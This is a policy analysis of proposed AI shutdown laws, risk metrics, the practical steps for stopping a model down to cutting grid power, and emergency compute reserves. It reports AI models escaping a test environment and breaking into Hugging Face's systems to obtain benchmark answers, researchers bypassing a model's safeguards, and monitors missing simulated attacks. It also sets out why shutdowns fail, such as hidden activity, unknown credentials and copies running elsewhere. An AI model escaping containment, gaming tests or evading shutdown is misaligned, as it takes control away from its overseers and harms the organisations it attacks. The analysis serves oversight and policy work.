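A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that petitions at the last moment could therefore be offline for a week before this step ends. Companies also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the review and does not say whether the court can suspend the order during the case, but federal courts can usually suspend agency orders, so this one probably could.

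There is a good reason to make companies obey a shutdown order before they challenge it. A model that is breaking into other companies' systems could finish the attack before a court rules. But a mistaken order then does damage before anyone outside DHS has reviewed it.

Only the company can use these procedures. A hospital that lost a model it relied on would have no right under the bill to ask for an exemption. DHS must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, but an individual order need only be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. Read strictly, that test leaves out the harm the shutdown itself would do. The drafters could correct this by adding a few words about disruption to the wording of the test.

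A company that breaks the general rules faces a fine of up to $2 million a day, and one that violates the emergency provisions, for example by defying an order, faces up to $20 million a day. DHS must give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine. The larger fine would ruin a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the bill's minimum, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. A company with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and would lose roughly a seventh of that revenue. If withdrawing its best model would cost more than the fine, it might prefer to pay, although the Attorney General could also sue for a court order.

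### Testing the trigger on two incidents

The text of the Lieu-Moran bill allows DHS to order a slowdown or shutdown only after an incident has occurred, even if a model is already known to be dangerous. Two summaries describe a broader power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says DHS could slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous". In the bill, the phrase "credible risk" appears only among the gentler measures that DHS must consider when it writes its rules, not in the provision on orders.

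The announcement also presents the bill as an answer to the Fable 5 episode and the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but neither case clearly fits the bill's wording.

A court would probably find that Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was not a covered incident. Nobody is known to have died or lost money because of it, and the model had not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown. DHS could argue that a model working outside its safeguards is pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, but this model was doing what Amazon's researchers asked after they got round the safeguards. The researchers' work might also count as structured testing, which the bill excludes. The announcement promises action against models with "insufficient guardrails", but no item on the bill's list matches that description.

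In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped a restricted test environment, reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems. According to Virtualization Review (2026), they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard test of hacking skill. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the advanced GPT-5.6 Sol was among them and that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Most people would expect a kill-switch law to cover this incident, but it began in a test.

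Under the bill, red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the red-teaming ended when the models got out. OpenAI could reply that the models were still working on the evaluation it had set them, and that this was "other structured testing", a term the bill does not define. DHS has the better argument about purpose, because the drafters presumably excluded tests on the grounds that simulated attacks hurt nobody, but this attack reached a real company's working systems.

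The models' goal raises a further doubt, because the bill defines loss of control by goals. OpenAI presumably wanted the models to do well on the benchmark, and they were trying to, though by a method nobody intended. DHS might argue instead that the models had altered their safety restrictions without authorisation, but escaping a restriction is not obviously the same as altering it.

The drafters cannot have had this case in mind, because the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models as involved, as Virtualization Review notes. Two amendments would remove most of the doubt. The testing exclusion could end as soon as a model reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to the test, and the definition of loss of control could cover unauthorised methods as well as unintended goals.

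### Acting on a forecast: California's recommendations

The House bill uses an event trigger, which requires that something has already happened. A judge can check whether ten people died, and an official with a grudge would find it hard to invent the deaths. But if the first serious event is a catastrophe, the trigger comes too late. A past event also matters only as evidence that another may follow, so shutting the model down achieves little if the developer has already repaired the fault.

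A forecast trigger lets officials act when they expect harm. They can act before the harm occurs, but others may not share their judgement, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. A measured threshold lets officials act when a number, such as a test score, passes a limit they fixed in advance. Developers can plan for it and officials have less room for favouritism, but a poor measure will stop the wrong models, and developers may learn to stay just under the limit.

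California has moved towards a forecast trigger. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). He returned to the idea in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. On 18 November he released recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The recommendations, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, mandatory verification of companies' containment protocols, and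 state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The governor's page does not define an emergency. The underlying report's test is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the danger passes. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards and update its guidance.

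The developer would be the first to be responsible for containing a fault. CalMatters, in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that the state's power is for when companies refuse to act, while the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan also includes companies that are unable to act. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, instead of the current 15 days, and 24 hours to report imminent catastrophic risks.

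Under these terms, California could have acted during the Hugging Face attack if the models were still loose and OpenAI had failed to stop them. The case for acting against Fable 5 would still be doubtful. The White House says Anthropic refused its requests, but a bypass that yields little more than other models already offer is poor evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

Acting early matters especially because the thresholds for harm can be very high. SB 53, California's 2025 law on large models, defines catastrophic risk partly by 50 or more deaths or more than $1 billion of theft or damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Its death threshold is five times the House bill's, and its dollar threshold is ten times as high.

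The recommendations go further on recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. They would let the state cap its development and use, and would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research. The state could impose a cap before any particular model had misbehaved, so the justification would rest almost entirely on forecasts.

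### Acting on a measurement: Mehta's metrics

In July 2026, Mehta proposed to replace part of this judgement with arithmetic. His scheme covers only the models that developers run internally, for their own research, testing and production, so it would have applied to the models in the Hugging Face evaluation but not to Fable 5's public release. His main metric estimates how widely a misaligned model could do damage:

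Effective Compute-at-Risk = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the effective number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used to train the model. Autonomy runs from 0, for a model that cannot act by itself, to 1, for the most autonomous system built so far. Reach also runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the share of users and other systems that the model could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model.

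Because the score is a product of its factors, a very powerful model in a sealed test environment scores close to zero. The Hugging Face attack shows why such a low score is dangerous. Mehta anticipates this problem by setting a minimum value for reach for any model above a certain capability and recalculating the score whenever the model's reach changes. In an escape, protection would depend mainly on the minimum, because no one would recalculate the score until they noticed the escape.

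His other two metrics concern testing. Cumulative Red-Team Hours adds up the time testers have spent attacking a model, with a discount for testers who are not independent or who have limited access. Hours spent with the model's weights and internals get no discount for access, while hours spent sending ordinary queries from outside count for a fifth. The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers put it under pressure or change its circumstances.

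Mehta considers a hypothetical research agent, Model X, with about 400 users inside a major developer. The agent also writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. The company has disclosed only part of what the agent's tools can do.

| Metric | Calculation | Result | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-Risk, central estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 | 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
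| Compute-at-Risk, cautious estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Red-Team Hours | 360 + 196 + 32 | 588 weighted hours | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness Score | Standing set of tests | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The cautious estimate, which uses the upper end of the plausible range for both autonomy and reach, decides the tier. A developer that reveals less gets a wider range and so a higher score, which gives developers a reason to disclose. Mehta attributes Model X's place in the top tier to partial disclosure, and the undisclosed tools affect the range for autonomy. But raising autonomy alone to 0.85 gives only 3.8 × 10²⁵, below the top-tier threshold, while raising reach alone to 0.25 gives 5.25 × 10²⁵, above it. The result therefore depends mostly on how far the agent could spread through the company's software, and a regulator would do better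 to ask about that first.

Testers spent 1,680 hours on Model X. The developer's own staff accounted for 1,200 of those, which Mehta counts at 30 per cent because the staff are not independent. A national safety institute's 80 hours count for only 32 because it had to work through the developer's interface. With full access to the model, they would count in full.

With these results, Model X would keep running, but the developer would have to restrict its outgoing network connections, stop it writing to the pipeline until an audit, add no new users or tools, and commission an independent evaluation. Mehta borrowed this graduated approach from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Developers would have to spend more on testing and containment for riskier models, just as banks must fund themselves with more capital if they hold riskier assets.

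Bank supervisors also watch for risks that build up across the industry. They compare credit with national income and can demand extra capital during a boom. Mehta's equivalent is a Capability Surge Index, which tracks how fast the leading developers' combined Compute-at-Risk is growing. It also tracks results on dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks for autonomous agents. Requirements would tighten during a surge and relax when progress slowed. Officials would have to respond to the index publicly but could depart from it if they gave reasons.

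Because the scales are relative, the most autonomous system always scores 1, however autonomous it becomes. If every developer's agents became twice as capable of acting alone, their autonomy scores would stay the same, and the core of the index would change only if compute or reach had also grown. The benchmark results might reveal the change, so they matter more than their supporting role suggests.

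Developers would also have an incentive to manipulate the scores. Banks did this with their own risk models, and regulators responded by requiring that a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard method. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits to limit manipulation by developers.

The paper reports no experiments, and every threshold in its example is illustrative. Nobody has shown that models with a Robustness Score of 0.62 cause more accidents than models with 0.75. Mehta acknowledges the criticism that his metrics are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance, and answers that pilot exercises would test and correct them. Until someone runs those exercises, the metrics are better suited to controls like those he proposes for Model X, where an error delays a project, than to an order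 that takes a public model away from millions of people. He already allows an exception for sudden jumps, under which controls could tighten at once if a model crossed a preset limit in a dangerous-capability test.

### How many false alarms to accept

Any trigger that works before harm occurs will sometimes stop a safe model. Suppose that shutting a model down would cost its developer and customers $2 billion, and that the shutdown would prevent a possible accident costing $50 billion. Let p be the probability of the accident if the model keeps running. Stopping the model costs $2 billion for certain, while leaving it on costs p × $50 billion on average. Officials should therefore stop it when

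p > cost of stopping ÷ harm averted = $2 billion ÷ $50 billion = 4 per cent

If the probability of an accident is 5 per cent, the expected loss from leaving the model on is $2.5 billion, so stopping it is worthwhile. But in 19 out of 20 such cases, there would have been no accident even if the model had stayed on. Officials who followed the rule perfectly would therefore look wrong nearly every time, and the companies they stopped would have a convincing complaint.

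The "compelling evidence" in California's trigger could mean evidence of a small but serious chance of catastrophe, or evidence that a catastrophe is more likely than not. On the second reading, officials would have to leave a model running if the probability of catastrophe were 40 per cent, even if the expected loss were $20 billion and a shutdown would cost $2 billion. A statute should specify which reading applies.

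This calculation assumes that the shutdown works completely. If copies of the model kept running elsewhere and the order prevented only half the harm, the threshold would double to 8 per cent. The calculation also assumes that officials must choose between a full shutdown and nothing. If they could prevent half the harm by disabling one capability for $200 million, that would be worth doing at any probability above 0.8 per cent. Going on to a full shutdown would cost another $1.8 billion and prevent another $25 billion of harm, so it would be worth doing only above 7.2 per cent. This is a strong argument for requiring the partial measures that DHS need only consider under the House bill.

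The probability is the hardest number to find, because there is no long record of AI accidents and the officials and developers who estimate it have interests of their own. The harm in the worst cases is just as uncertain. If an official put it at $10 trillion, the threshold would fall to 0.02 per cent. Nobody can distinguish a probability that small from zero, so the rule would justify stopping almost any frontier model.

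Money is also a poor measure when a shutdown could kill people, for instance in a hospital that depends on the model. And the calculation considers each decision in isolation. After several false alarms, developers may report fewer incidents and customers may move to models that no official can switch off. A developer that trusts officials to intervene may take less care.

The formula ignores the value of waiting. Officials should usually wait if another day of testing would show whether a bypass is serious and little can go wrong in that day, but they should not wait if the model is already spreading through other companies' systems.

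### The bills before Congress and in California

Congress received two more proposals in November. On 19 November, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An updated FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security, broaden incident reporting and add civil penalties for near misses. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes both proposals. It was published by Bureau of AI, which is a risk-management website, not a government agency.

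It objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence would be enough, so whoever holds the power will have to decide under pressure. This criticism is fair for the SAFE AI Act outline but somewhat less fair for California, where the underlying report offers a fuller test. However it is worded, a trigger based on a forecast will still require judgement. A written finding, which the Atlantic Council also wants, would be more useful to a court if it had to name the lesser measures that officials had considered.

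Near misses could provide some of the missing evidence about probability, but a law that fined developers for near misses would give them a reason to keep quiet. Fining them instead for failing to report a near miss would avoid this.

None of these powers was law in late November 2026. California's recommendations need legislation, which members can propose from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Lieu said in August that he wanted the AI Kill Switch Act passed this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but no committee had voted on it by then. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January.

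The next Congress may be friendlier, though President Trump opposes binding rules on AI. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, writes that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He sees some signs of majorities that large for kill switches, but is more confident of support for tighter export controls on China. Supporters of the House bill would have to reintroduce it, which would give them a chance to rewrite the testing exclusion.

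## Carrying out a shutdown order, from the developer to the power supply

A shutdown order has no effect until someone with access to the right machines carries it out. In the Brown University white paper of 28 October 2026, Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the developer failed to do so, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system quickly enough. They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have left even the decision unclear, including what a kill switch would turn off and when officials could justify using it.

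The Brown team takes its definition of loss of control from a 2025 report on emergency preparedness by Elika Somani, Anjay Friedman, Henry Wu and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research institute. Under this definition, control is lost when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary breakdowns and from crimes that people commit with AI, because officials can order an owner to act in those cases.

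### Six steps, from monitoring to the grid

The white paper arranges the possible responses in six steps, with the least precise and most costly last. The steps, actors and reasons for failure in this table come from the paper, but the speeds are rough estimates.

| Step | Who acts | How fast | Who else loses service | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer, deployer | Minutes, if the monitor notices | Nobody | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
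| Voluntarily cutting network access or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Minutes, once they know the account | Anyone who shares the account | The system holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Minutes to hours | Everyone who uses the model | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | Hours if willing, longer if a court must compel it | Potentially every customer in the building | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
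| Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Probably days | Everyone who shares the connections | Officials miss one connection, or their legal powers don't fit |
| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | No fast legal route, and backup power can then last for days | Everyone in the building, possibly neighbours | Backup power, or compute abroad |

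Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use a system.

The paper's main example is the mid-sized firm whose adapted model the original developer can't switch off. The firm's agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments, while the firm's logs show nothing wrong. Nobody has a full list of the accounts the agent uses. Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderate case. They think officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake.

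Officials would need to consider cutting the power supply if the developer would not or could not act, if the system had compromised the monitoring and credentials, or if nobody could agree in time that the system was out of control. The paper warns against treating a combination of these as bad luck, because a capable system could cause them by deceiving the people in charge.

Agreement could be hard to reach even without deception. On 13 November 2026, a communications failure stopped US flights for nearly five hours, and a bank, an airline and Microsoft had separate failures around the same time. Three days later, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on Fox News that "super intelligence" might be contributing. He attributed the theory to an unnamed expert and offered no technical evidence, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). Investigators of the flight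 failure were examining a router installation in Arkansas. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Mullin's department would decide whether an AI system had caused an incident that justified a shutdown.

### What developers and cloud providers can do

No one can stop a model faster or more precisely than the developer that hosts it. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the evening the government's order arrived and left its older models running. OpenAI set itself a tighter deadline after the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads the reasoning that OpenAI's agents write out as they work and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a confused or divided team should end up stopping the agents.

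OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, though it is easier to build a monitor for an attack one has already studied than for a future one.

Anthropic's results show how much a monitor can miss. The company designed 40 simulated attacks and ran its monitor on each of them ten times. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. The other 12 must each have been caught between one and nine times, so the monitor made between 92 and 188 catches in 400 attempts, an average of 23 to 47 per cent per run. A real attack may allow only one run. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

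A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account without understanding the model, but this may also stop unrelated work, such as payroll, that the customer runs from the same account. Some companies sell more precise controls. MuleSoft, which belongs to Salesforce, has an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says the order works even if the agent resists.

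Such products work inside one organisation. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security tracks agents, said a universal switch was "near impossible to implement today". He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's agents out.

### The building and its network connections

Many data centres are colocation sites, where dozens of firms may keep their own machines in one building. If the operator knows which machines are running the agent, it can switch off those alone. If it doesn't, it may have to shut down the whole building, including any machines a hospital or bank keeps there. An operator that refuses to shut machines down will probably do so only under a court order. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts a slow route to a shutdown, but the realistic one when private firms won't act voluntarily.

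Cutting the network leaves the machines on, so it preserves evidence while preventing the agent from reaching anything outside. Without the operator's help, officials would have to contact every company that carries traffic in or out. Large data centres buy connections from several carriers so that one fault can't take them offline, which also makes them harder to isolate deliberately.

### Cutting the power

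US electricity law has no procedure for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away, as Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the AI agent could be running somewhere else.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. They cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connections and kept running on backup power.

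Northern Virginia, home to one of the world's densest groups of data centres, shows how well backup power works. In July 2024, 60 data centres there disconnected from the grid simultaneously, removing 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to da Costa in *What Happens To The Power Grid If Thousands of AI Data Centers*. The following summer, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. The data centres it served used backup power for several days, according to the state's environmental agency, cited by Gottlieb in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

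An order to the utility to cut power would therefore have to come with an order to the operator to turn off its generators. But an operator willing to do that could switch off the servers instead. Cutting grid power adds little unless officials can also take physical control of the site or wait for the fuel to run out.

A sudden disconnection can also disturb the grid. In July 2026, lights flickered from Washington to Chicago when data-centre demand dropped off the regional grid, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*, by the design company ZURB, puts the drop at 3,100 megawatts in about 30 seconds. The 60 data centres of 2024 averaged 25 megawatts each, so disconnecting one of them would cause less than a hundredth of that shock. Disconnecting a very large site could cause a much bigger one. *Multiscale Grid Intelligence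 to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection*, by Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield, reports plans for sites of up to 5,000 megawatts.

The same source notes that a grid connection can take more than five years, which encourages companies to generate their own power. A utility cannot cut off power to a site that never joined the grid. It is uncertain how many such sites will be built, because investors lack information about their reliability and may decline to finance them, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

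### Finding the machines

Before anyone can cut off a building, they have to know which one it is. This is harder for a model in use than for one in training, because using a model takes far less computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (a number in the model's weights) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Producing a token of an answer takes about two operations per parameter. For a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training text:

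Training = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

One token of output = 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP

If each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, training would take 20,000 chips about 87 days. One copy of the finished model, writing 100 tokens a second, would need a tenth of one chip's processing capacity. Its weights might not fit in one chip's memory, but they could fit in an eight-chip server the size of a large suitcase. A single escaped copy could therefore run without the large data centres a company needs to serve millions of customers.

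Researchers argued for controlling compute partly because it is easy to see. A 2024 paper by academics and industry experts, some of them from OpenAI, called it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", according to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*. This description fits 20,000 chips much better than eight.

Even the largest sites are hard to count. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* reports that a Harvard team had to use satellite images to compile a list of 403 very large US data centres, using data up to April 2025. The lead researcher, Gianluca Guidi, told CBS News that the country now has more than twice as many and that the industry is growing "faster than anyone can track it" (*Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some*). Officials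 looking for a single server would have to rely on companies' billing and network records.

### What no order can reach

No order can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that the AI Kill Switch Act as written does not cover open-weight models, because their developers can't repair copies that other people hold and may have changed. The sponsors may later include such models in an alert system, according to his office. An alert could help companies defend themselves, but it wouldn't stop the model. The government could also press American cloud companies not to run a particular model, though this would not affect people who run it on their own machines.

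Stolen copies of a closed model are equally out of the developer's reach. Copies it has licensed to other firms are easier to shut down, because it at least knows whom to contact.

The US government can reach an American company's servers abroad by giving the company an order, which is how Europeans lost access to Fable 5. It needs another government's help to reach those of a foreign company. Colgan and colleagues, who consider only US domestic authority, say a power cut is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

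For RAND, Michael Vermeer also examined three drastic options against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the system. He found the technical options unreliable and planning before a crisis essential. The pulse and the internet shutdown would also cut off the communications that responders need.

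Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Planning for incidents in which control can't be regained means investing now in resilience, so that an AI would have less to attack. A shutdown plan is useful only when control can still be regained, as in the moderate emergency that the Brown team describes.

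### Building the control in beforehand

Some researchers want to build the control into the chips. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. To stop a system, the licensing body would refuse to renew its chips' licences. With 30-day licences, a dangerous model could keep running for a month. One-day licences would stop it within a day, but a breakdown in the licensing service could then take every licensed chip offline.

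Versions of the technology exist, but Axios reports that the think tank considers them too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker. The countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to require the mechanism. A new requirement would not affect chips already in use unless their owners could add the control later.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a built-in switch is itself a security risk. The objection is serious for licensed chips, because anyone who took over the licensing system could disable hospitals and banks along with the dangerous model. It is weaker for hosted models, which developers can already turn off.

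*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines chip licences with limits on training compute and a global register of chips, backed by checks on buyers and chip locations. The paper acknowledges that not all of these mechanisms are ready, particularly those that require changes to hardware. The aim is to prevent the training of dangerous models, but a limit on training would not stop a model that already exists.

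The register could help with a shutdown, depending on what it lists. The paper mentions that some proposals set a threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A cluster that fast could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, another threshold in such proposals, in about 28 hours. It would need about 100,000 chips, each running at a full speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A register limited to clusters of that size would leave out the eight-chip server, which a register of individual chips could include.

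In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed halting the training of new frontier models for about ten years by having factories switch to "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, a co-author, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips could also be set to run only approved models. That option matters more for an emergency stop, because withdrawing a model's approval might disable it wherever such chips were running it. The proposal is still a working paper, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow AI through regulation.

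Electricity contracts offer a more modest control. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, can already make cryptocurrency miners cut their demand to 5 per cent of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. That power is meant for managing the grid, but a similar clause for AI data centres could replace slow court proceedings. It would have to cover backup generators as well.

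Software controls are further along. On 28 September, Nvidia launched Sentry, which monitors agents and quarantines those that leave their permitted boundaries, according to IT Brew. Customers choose whether to use such products. Compulsory measures in the United States are still proposals. They include the House bill, California's recommendations and a Senate bill, announced in September, that would add an "emergency button".

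### How to recognise a real shutdown plan

A shutdown plan should name the people who can act and deputies who can be reached at night. It should cover the cloud provider, the data-centre operator and the network carriers as well as the developer, because the developer may not discover that it needs them until its own controls have failed. Each needs to know in advance whose orders to accept and how to check that an order is genuine.

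The plan should also specify which signs trigger which step. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, and recommends that organisations agree on protocols before a system crosses a critical threshold. Staff will then spend less time arguing about whether an incident is an emergency.

Another good sign is an inventory of every site where the model runs, the backup power and network connections at each site, and every outside firm that holds a copy of the model. For agents, the inventory should also list their credentials and the tasks they have handed to other programs. Outsiders may not be allowed to see it, but they can ask when someone last checked it against the machines.

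The best evidence that a shutdown order works is a timed exercise. *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky) describes one for a network operator. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated tasks, including a queued message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the company withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently, without taking a green light on a dashboard as proof, that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, and any tasks the agent had delegated were cancelled.

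The same exercise could be extended to a frontier model by including a cloud provider that is slow to answer, a site with backup generators, and a hospital that has to switch to another service. The clock should start at the first warning, because a switch that works in seconds helps little if the team needs six hours to agree that something is wrong. If a developer publishes the results of a drill, outsiders should look for how long it took, what failed, and when the company tested the repair.

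## Keeping compute and models available in an emergency

A hospital that loses its AI model needs another model, machines to run it on, or staff who can manage without it. The US government has worked on emergency computing since 2020, but mainly for scientists and the armed forces. None of the main proposals would guarantee service to ordinary users.

### The COVID-19 consortium and the 2021 blueprint

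In March 2020, government laboratories, universities and companies formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to lend supercomputers to researchers studying the virus. By October 2021 it had 43 members, whose machines could together perform more than 600 petaflops, or 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The consortium had reviewed over 180 proposals and supported more than 100 projects, on subjects from the structure of the virus to the delivery of medical supplies. The organisers had a working procedure within a week, largely because they borrowed the National Science Foundation's system for reviewing proposals.

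The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the White House plan for a permanent successor, gives these figures and describes the consortium's faults. The members had no formal partnership agreements, so they supported only open, publishable research. That excluded much private work on treatments, and the consortium did little for patient care. The loans also delayed other science and overloaded the staff who ran the machines.

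Under the blueprint, a programme office would enrol computer owners before a crisis, including federal laboratories, universities and cloud companies. Their agreements would settle access, payment and intellectual property. The office would write criteria for activating the reserve in each kind of crisis, and a separate federal body would approve the activation. In a crisis nobody had planned for, the office could still ask that body to act. Everyone would take part in an exercise at least once a year.

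The government could compensate federally funded computing centres by buying them extra capacity whenever they installed a new system. A centre would use the extra machines for its own work in normal times. In return, it would hand over a much larger share of the whole system in an emergency. The blueprint leaves open how to pay commercial cloud companies.

The office would cost an estimated $2 million a year and the software linking the machines another $2 million. The capacity would cost 20 per cent of what an agency invests in computing, or $100 million for an agency that invests $500 million a year.

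Progress since then has been slow. In August 2024, the research institute IDA ran an exercise in which 20 experts worked through two imaginary disasters, a natural-gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and a volcanic eruption in the Pacific Northwest. IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025) reports that the reserve still had no settled scope and that agencies lacked the legal authority to cooperate properly. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, now has a pilot office for the reserve, but the latest activity it lists is a workshop in March 2025.

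Even a finished reserve would suit research better than daily services, because its users would have to submit proposals and promise to publish their data and code. A hospital whose model suddenly stopped working couldn't go through that process, and it couldn't publish its patients' records.

### Two proposals from 2026

In a letter to congressional leaders on 26 May, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical operators on which the government could run frontier models (Lehane, 2026). He argued that new models arrive every few months, while new computing capacity takes much longer to install. He gave the example of Venado, a supercomputer already installed at Los Alamos National Laboratory when researchers there wanted to run OpenAI's o3 model.

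Lehane compared this supply to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, while conceding that there were differences. One large difference is that unused chip time, unlike oil, can't be saved for later. Chips also become outdated, so Lehane wanted the capacity to be "refreshable", which means the government would have to keep buying it.

OpenAI has a commercial interest because it sells models that would run on these machines. The letter also promotes two of its cybersecurity programmes by name. The argument about timing is still sound, because an agency can't install a data centre in the week it needs one. Congress could meet the need without favouring OpenAI by requiring machines that can run several developers' models.

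The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a technology and national security think tank, proposes a Strategic Compute Reserve for the Pentagon. Its analyst Andreas Theodoropoulos wants the military to negotiate access to commercial data centres, and to secure and certify them, in peacetime so that they could switch to classified work in a war. He cites the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, a US military campaign, when use of the Maven targeting system rose by 4,425 per cent to a peak of 20 billion tokens a day.

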